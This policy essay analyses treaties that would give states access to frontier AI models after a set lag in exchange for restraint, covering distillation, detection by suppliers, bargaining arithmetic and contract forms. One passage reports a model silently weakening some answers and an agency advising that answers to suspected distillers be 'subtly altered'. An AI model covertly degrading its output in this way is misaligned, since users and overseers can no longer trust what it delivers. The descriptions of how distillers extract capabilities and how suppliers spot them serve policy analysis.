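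Researchers and officials also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, finds that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot's teams of cooperating agents came from its own research. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. His view seems safer, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the 800,000 examples it used to train student models from R1.

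### Would anyone notice a breach?

Distilling a general-purpose model from the supplier's outputs would probably break a state's promise not to develop frontier AI. But a ministry might reasonably use those outputs to train a small tutoring model for a minority language. The agreement would have to distinguish between the two, for example by allowing small models for registered purposes and banning all other training on the supplier's outputs.

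Limits on training computation would catch only some breaches. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If a student model has 32 billion parameters and each exchange has 2,000 tokens, training once on as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Training once on the 151 million attributed to Alibaba would take about 6 × 10^22. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would monitor the larger run but might not know about the smaller one, and both would be well below the 10^24 FLOP level at which training is banned.

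Training the base model from scratch is much harder to hide. With 15 trillion tokens, it would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the ban's limit. However, a state can download a base model instead. An agreement could add the base model's computation to the student's total, so that a small amount of further training on a large downloaded model still counts as a large project. Inspectors would then need to know what the state's data centres are training as well as how many chips they hold.

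The supplier can also check its own records for signs that a recipient is training on its outputs. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of similar requests that focus on a few skills useful for training. The three agencies recommend watching for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscriptions. But high volume alone would be weak evidence of such training. If 500,000 officials each made 20 requests a day, the government would send 10 million a day, more than three times Alibaba's reported peak. At that rate, it would match MiniMax's whole campaign in less than a day and a half.

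The content of the requests is more revealing, but it may include tax records or cabinet papers that the recipient doesn't want a foreign company to read. An auditor whom both governments trust could review flagged samples inside the recipient's territory and report only whether they look like training data. The recipient could also register its large automated jobs in advance, which would make unexplained ones easier to find.

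### What defences cost honest users

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The company restricts access to Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that try to extract it, and limits or bans accounts that keep trying. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue, since distillers are paying customers.

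The restrictions also burden honest customers. Some developers have to change their software to fit the new rules, and Anthropic now charges for many blocked requests. It puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. That is low for one person, but at a rate of 0.1%, a government making 10 million requests a day would have 10,000 wrongly blocked. If the recipient is keeping its promise, every alarm is false. An alarm should therefore lead to a review by the auditor, and the supplier shouldn't be able to suspend access because of alarms alone.

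Secret defences would be worse for a recipient than visible ones, because a supplier could use them to provide a worse model than the agreement promises without the recipient knowing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it silently weakened some answers, then apologised and switched to a visible fallback. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation, but according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, it applied to work on developing advanced AI, and distillation already had a visible fallback. The three agencies now advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. The agreement should require notice of every downgrade, even though this would also help a cheat learn what triggers them.

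### Does distillation justify a longer lag?

The supplier's argument is that a newer model is a better teacher. Let L be the recipient's guaranteed lag and D the time it needs to make a student, plus the months of progress that the student loses compared with its teacher. Let P be the lag of the best teacher it could reach without the guarantee. The student then trails the frontier by:

min(L, P) + D

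Suppose D is three months and the recipient has no other teacher. With a nine-month lag, its student would be twelve months behind the frontier, and with a three-month lag, six. Each month the supplier cuts from the lag also brings the best model the recipient could train a month closer to the frontier. Leicht also worries that a developer can't easily recover its research costs if it has only six months before someone distils its model. He expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and more political conditions on access.

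But P is often close to zero. If the recipient's companies can buy the supplier's newest model on the day it goes on sale, a dishonest government can collect answers through them, and its student will be three months behind whether L is three months or nine. Rivals outside the agreement can also buy the model and train on its answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A longer lag for a recipient under an agreement would not have delayed MiniMax.

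The student also has to be better than the open-weight models the recipient can download. With the best of these about three months behind the public frontier in December 2026, a student six or twelve months behind would hardly be worth training. While open models stay that close, fear of distillation is a weak reason to extend the lag on guaranteed access from three months to nine.

Suppliers can answer that open models are close partly because of distillation. If defences improved everywhere, P would rise, open models would fall further behind, and the model a recipient is guaranteed access to might become the best teacher left. That argument is sound, but defences haven't improved everywhere yet. Anthropic warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences. Even a 99% cut, applied evenly, would leave about 1.5 million of the 151 million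 exchanges attributed to Alibaba, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models on R1's outputs.

The argument is much stronger for models that nobody can buy. If a supplier gave a recipient an unreleased model, or the full reasoning that ordinary customers don't see, distillers would gain a teacher model they couldn't get elsewhere. That could justify delaying access until public release or withholding the raw reasoning. In Anthropic's test, replacing the reasoning with summaries lowered the student model's score by 8.6 percentage points. A supplier can provide summaries instead of raw reasoning without making the recipient's schools and hospitals wait for the model.

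A recipient can also offer assurances that anonymous customers can't, such as registering its accounts, declaring its training projects and allowing inspections of its data centres. If it does, the supplier runs less risk of undetected distillation in selling to the recipient than to the public, and so has little reason to give the recipient access later than the public.

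## What lag could both sides accept?

A supplier and a recipient can agree on a lag only if each does better by signing than by refusing. How each side does depends on what the recipient would use without the agreement, which for most states is an open-weight model that they can download and keep. Suppose that model is W months behind the public frontier and guaranteed access is L months behind. The guarantee then puts the recipient W − L months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Call this advantage x. If L is greater than W, x is zero, because the recipient can still use the open-weight model.

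The recipient signs only if:

gx + B ≥ P

Here g is the yearly value of each month of advantage, B is the value of any other benefits, and P is what the recipient's own programme is worth to it, including the independence it brings. The supplier signs only if:

R ≥ cx + K

R is the yearly value of the recipient's restraint, c is the lead and revenue the supplier loses for each month of advantage, and K is the cost to the supplier of the other benefits.

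For illustration, suppose each month of advantage is worth $1 billion a year to the recipient and costs the supplier $1.5 billion. The other benefits are worth $1 billion and cost the supplier the same amount. The recipient values its programme at $5 billion, and the supplier values the recipient's restraint at $8.5 billion. The recipient then needs an advantage of at least four months (4 + 1 = 5), and the supplier can afford at most five (7.5 + 1 = 8.5).

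If the best open-weight model is nine months behind the frontier, as private tests suggested, a lag of four to five months suits both sides. If it is only three months behind, as public benchmarks showed in December 2026, the recipient would need a model one month newer than anything on sale, so with these benefits on offer, the two sides could agree only if the supplier shared an unreleased model. An agreement can therefore stop making sense because open-weight models have improved, even though neither side has broken it.

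Neither side would know what lags the other could accept. A recipient has a reason to exaggerate what its programme is worth, and a supplier has a reason to play down how much it wants the recipient's restraint. They could therefore fail to agree even when some lag would suit both.

Many states can already buy the newest model on the day it goes on sale. They would fall back on the open-weight model only if someone cut them off, so for them the guarantee is insurance. A state that expects to lose access one year in ten would value a four-month advantage at about $0.4 billion a year instead of $4 billion. The guarantee would also cost the supplier less, since it sells the model to that state anyway.

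### When the guaranteed model is older than the free one

Once L exceeds W, the agreement depends entirely on its other benefits. In the example, the supplier would have to raise them from $1 billion to $5 billion a year. It could afford this, but the agreement would then be mainly aid, with access to an old model included.

Computing capacity is the most obvious benefit to offer, because a state can download a large open-weight model without having the machines to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that a domestic system to run models for government and critical infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions, and testing models and training staff costs tens of millions a year. A supplier could also offer engineers, help securing data centres, or early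 warning of software flaws.

That package might persuade a state that has only planned a national programme. It would hardly tempt the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

### Sharing technology to stop a race

Stafford and Trager model a similar bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. A leader and a laggard compete over a technology that benefits whoever deploys it but spreads the risks to everyone. The laggard gives up one type of technology, and in return, the leader shares other kinds of technical knowledge. No court enforces the pact, so it lasts only while both sides prefer to keep it.

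Simply paying the laggard can fail because the leader can't credibly promise to keep paying. Once the laggard has fallen far enough behind, the leader can stop without fear. In a technology-sharing bargain, the laggard can still threaten to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind can't make a convincing threat, so the leader has little reason to share. A laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to quit the race for anything the leader would offer.

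This result supports guaranteed access less than it first seems to. A state keeps the techniques it learns, but when it uses a model hosted on the supplier's machines, it keeps only the answers. Hosted access is therefore closer to the payments that the leader can't credibly promise. Giving the recipient model weights or training its engineers would preserve more of its threat, which is also why suppliers will be slower to agree to it.

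Stafford and Trager also show that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through the arithmetic in a related model, where two countries pause frontier development and each could secretly resume. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If the other side detects a cheat in time with probability p, the cheat can expect:

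3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This falls to 2.5 when p is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of timely detection is enough, because a cheat gains 0.7 by succeeding but loses 1.5 if caught in time.

Although that level of monitoring would deter a rational government, any secret advance that did happen would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most that Gan's countries would accept. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and some of them aren't based on evidence.

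"In time" means before the cheating country catches up with its paused rival. Gan starts with a follower that needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so that time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months.

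Under an access bargain, unlike under a pause, the supplier keeps advancing, so a recipient that breaks its promise has to catch up with a frontier that is still moving. But the computing capacity that might persuade a recipient to sign would also help it cheat. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A supplier that offers computers as a benefit should therefore insist on inspecting what they run.

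### How the recipient loses leverage

After a state closes its programme, engineers leave and chips age. Suppose that over three years the value of the programme it could restart falls from $5 billion a year to $2 billion. If the best open-weight model is still nine months behind the frontier, the recipient would now stay in the agreement for a one-month lead over that model, instead of the four months it needed before. The supplier could lengthen the lag from five months to eight without losing the recipient, and would save $4.5 billion a year. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party makes a commitment that is costly to reverse and the other then demands better terms.

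Rejoining the frontier after a pause quickly becomes more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a state that stopped for three years would have to pay 43 times as much to train a frontier model. It could regain its old level for much less, because better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability about every eight months. Rebuilding its three-year-old model would take about a twentieth of the original computation.

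Leicht distinguishes three ways a supplier might exploit a dependent customer. It could raise prices or quietly provide a weaker model. It could ration access when computing power is short and blame constraints the customer can't check. Or it could cut the customer off entirely, which would destroy its reputation as a supplier for years. The first two seem more likely to follow an access agreement, because they are profitable and easy to deny.

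A supplier could also use the agreement to remove the recipient's alternatives. Dennis and colleagues warn of conditions that forbid competing models or require the supplier's own cloud service. They point to the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which restrictive patent and licensing terms made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology.

Washington has considered something similar for Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which would tell governments they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project by American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

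### Remedies

Leicht proposes that American allies offer cheap or reserved energy to American companies that build data centres on their territory. In return, the companies would guarantee the allies access to frontier models. If a company broke this promise, the host country would cut its power and the company would lose its investment. The companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to cut off access.

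Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion, far more than the $4.5 billion a year that the supplier saves by lengthening the lag in the example. But the equipment loses value fast. If the whole site lost a third of its value each year, about $12 billion would remain at stake after three years, and the recipient's leverage would have shrunk. Cutting the power would also shut down any local services that depended on the site. And lobbying takes time, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic had to obey Washington's order at once.

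Few states can make such an offer on good terms. Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kenya, however, has turned its geothermal power into a similar bargaining asset.

A fine for late delivery would have to exceed what the supplier gains from delay, which in the example is $4.5 billion a year. The supplier's government would have to accept the penalty too, since it can make delivery illegal. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend government-level assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a right to buy a fallback. The published criteria may be worth more than the money, because compensation wouldn't keep a hospital system running.

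The parties should put in writing a right to resume development, which follows most directly from Stafford and Trager's model. Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Exit clauses can cause disputes too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal after extraordinary events, but the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's use of that right.

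For agreements to limit AI, Finke suggests four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. This is meant to stop members from falling behind an outsider. A recipient restarting its programme would need longer, since it has to find researchers as well as buildings, so the supplier should have to continue access throughout the notice period. An agreement could also free the recipient automatically if the supplier exceeds the maximum lag for, say, 60 days, which would avoid an argument about what counts as extraordinary.

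The right is worth little unless the state can still train models. The state could keep a small team working below an agreed limit on computation, but the supplier is offering access in exchange for a reduction in this same capacity. If the team were large enough to protect the state fully, the supplier would get little restraint in return.

Ten recipients could pool their bargaining power by agreeing to treat a breach against one as a breach against all. In the example, a supplier that extracted $4.5 billion a year from one of them would risk losing all ten recipients' restraint, which is worth $85 billion.

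The supplier would naturally respond by trying to divide the group. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the United States restored access selectively in June 2026, starting with trusted partners, and that such discretion makes access a reward for political alignment. Brookings describes how easily Europe divides even without outside pressure, as governments compete over where to put computing sites and whose national champion should lead.

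Europe, Japan and South Korea have bargaining power because they supply lithography machines, memory and materials that the American AI industry needs. Leicht wants middle powers to use such positions aggressively. Brookings thinks threats would provoke the confrontation a coalition is trying to avoid, and would rather encourage restraint by making mutual dependence visible. The Brookings approach seems better for reaching an agreement, but a coalition that has ruled out retaliation can't do much if the agreement is broken.

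### Import, build, download or restrict

Leicht makes the strongest case for importing. He wants governments to negotiate national framework agreements that cover both public services and private firms, to use several suppliers, and to build software that lets them swap one model for another. A few high-security data centres at home would handle the most sensitive work. He has also set out, with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies.

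He objects to building mainly because national projects fail slowly. A government that has spent a few hundred million on its own frontier model can reassure itself for years that the project is going well, and meanwhile may push its ministries and companies to use a worse model. He would still maintain one developer slightly behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback for European allies.

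Leicht's own forecast gives importers a reason to negotiate soon. He expects access to become scarcer because every answer a model gives uses chips that could serve someone else, and because Washington may give American firms first claim on those chips. A state would probably get better terms while developers are still competing for new markets.

Brookings favours joint development by Europe, Japan and South Korea, but doesn't expect them to match American or Chinese models in every area. They would share large training runs, computing sites and testing, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care about who controls the system. South Korea shows that a smaller country can produce serious models. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese.

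Funding is the main weakness. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. Joint projects can also remain dependent on American chips. Japan's Noetra initiative, which develops models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips that remain subject to American export rules.

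A joint model improves the recipients' outside option in bargaining over the lag only if it beats the best open-weight model or if open-weight developers stop publishing their models. The second possibility is the better argument for building a joint model, since nobody can promise that those developers will keep publishing.

Relying on open weights is far cheaper. It also gives a state free bargaining power, because any guarantee has to improve on what the state can download. Leicht considers open weights unreliable, since developers with impressive models find it hard to give them away and still make money. Woodward and Rogoyski also see a political risk. In July 2026, when Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, states relying on them faced the prospect that one government might limit both guaranteed access and the open-weight alternative. Woodward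 and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights at home, with enough machines to run them, and to rehearse switching over.

Officials who want to restrict access have serious reasons. Leicht points out that many countries have barely begun to secure their data centres, so thieves would target weights held there. Intelligence agencies would also like to know which software flaws a new model can find while those flaws are still unfixed. An ally would find that motive much harder to accept than protection against misuse.

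Woodward and Rogoyski compare such restrictions to American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. The government classified encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dismantled most of the controls by 2000. They add that a restriction can still do real harm for months or years before it fails. While open-weight models remain close behind the frontier, a broad restriction mainly hurts states that obey the rules. The strongest security case is for restricting a short list of abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

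A recipient can import the newest model, keep an open-weight one in reserve, and help pay for a joint project at the same time. The reserve costs so little compared with the other two that it makes sense under any agreement.

### Forms of contract

The form of the contract determines who bears the risk that progress speeds up or developers stop releasing models. The figures below assume progress of either 14 index points a year, the recent average, or 28.

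| Form | If progress doubles in speed | If public releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed six-month maximum | The gap grows from 7 points to 14 | The recipient catches up with the public frontier within six months, but the internal frontier may move on |
| Six months or 7 points, whichever limit the recipient reaches first | The permitted lag falls to three months | Both measured gaps close, and unreleased progress goes uncounted |
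| A lag that falls from nine months to four and a half with compliance | The gap stays at about 10.5 points | Further reductions bring no newer model |
| Emergency suspension of up to 30 days | The recipient misses more progress during each suspension | The supplier can withhold progress without ever invoking the clause |

A lag of a fixed number of months is the easiest to write and check, and it suits a supplier that expects progress to accelerate. The recipient carries nearly all the risk, so it should ask for a short term. Finke considers a fixed term that ends with a conference where members vote on extending the agreement. Developers might prepare for the end of such an agreement, and a recipient that has lost its engineers will have less leverage at the conference than it had at the signing.

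Setting both a time limit and a benchmark limit, and applying whichever is stricter, protects the recipient whether progress is slow or fast. If progress slowed to 7 points a year, the benchmark limit alone would allow a delay of twelve months, but the time limit would hold it to six. A sudden jump would cause difficulty for the supplier. If one release raised the frontier by 9 points, the recipient could demand a newer model the same day, before anyone had finished testing it for foreign use. A grace period of 30 days would deal with most such cases.

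A lag that shrinks with compliance gives the recipient more to lose each year by cheating. For example, it could start at nine months and fall by a month and a half after each clean annual inspection, reaching four and a half months after three years. The serious flaw in this schedule is that the supplier owes the newest models when the recipient is least able to enforce the promise. If progress has doubled in speed by then, three years of good behaviour will have left the recipient no closer to the frontier in ability. A better schedule would start with a fairly short lag and lengthen it after a proven breach.

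Suppliers will want the power to suspend access in an emergency, whatever else they sign. Limiting that power matters more than limiting the lag in one respect, because a suspended recipient loses the whole service, while a lagging one still has an earlier model. The agreement should let the supplier suspend only the model with the problem and require it to keep the previous one running. It should also require a stated reason and limit the total days of suspension each year, or a supplier could impose one 30-day suspension after another indefinitely. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 would have fallen within such a limit.

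None of the four forms accounts for what the recipient could get without the agreement. In the first example, a five-month lag was acceptable because open-weight models were nine months behind. If that gap shrank to three months during the agreement, the supplier could meet every deadline and still provide nothing better than what the recipient could download. The parties could reopen the terms whenever an open-weight model matches the guaranteed one on agreed private tests. The supplier would then have to shorten the lag, increase the other benefits or release the recipient from its promise.
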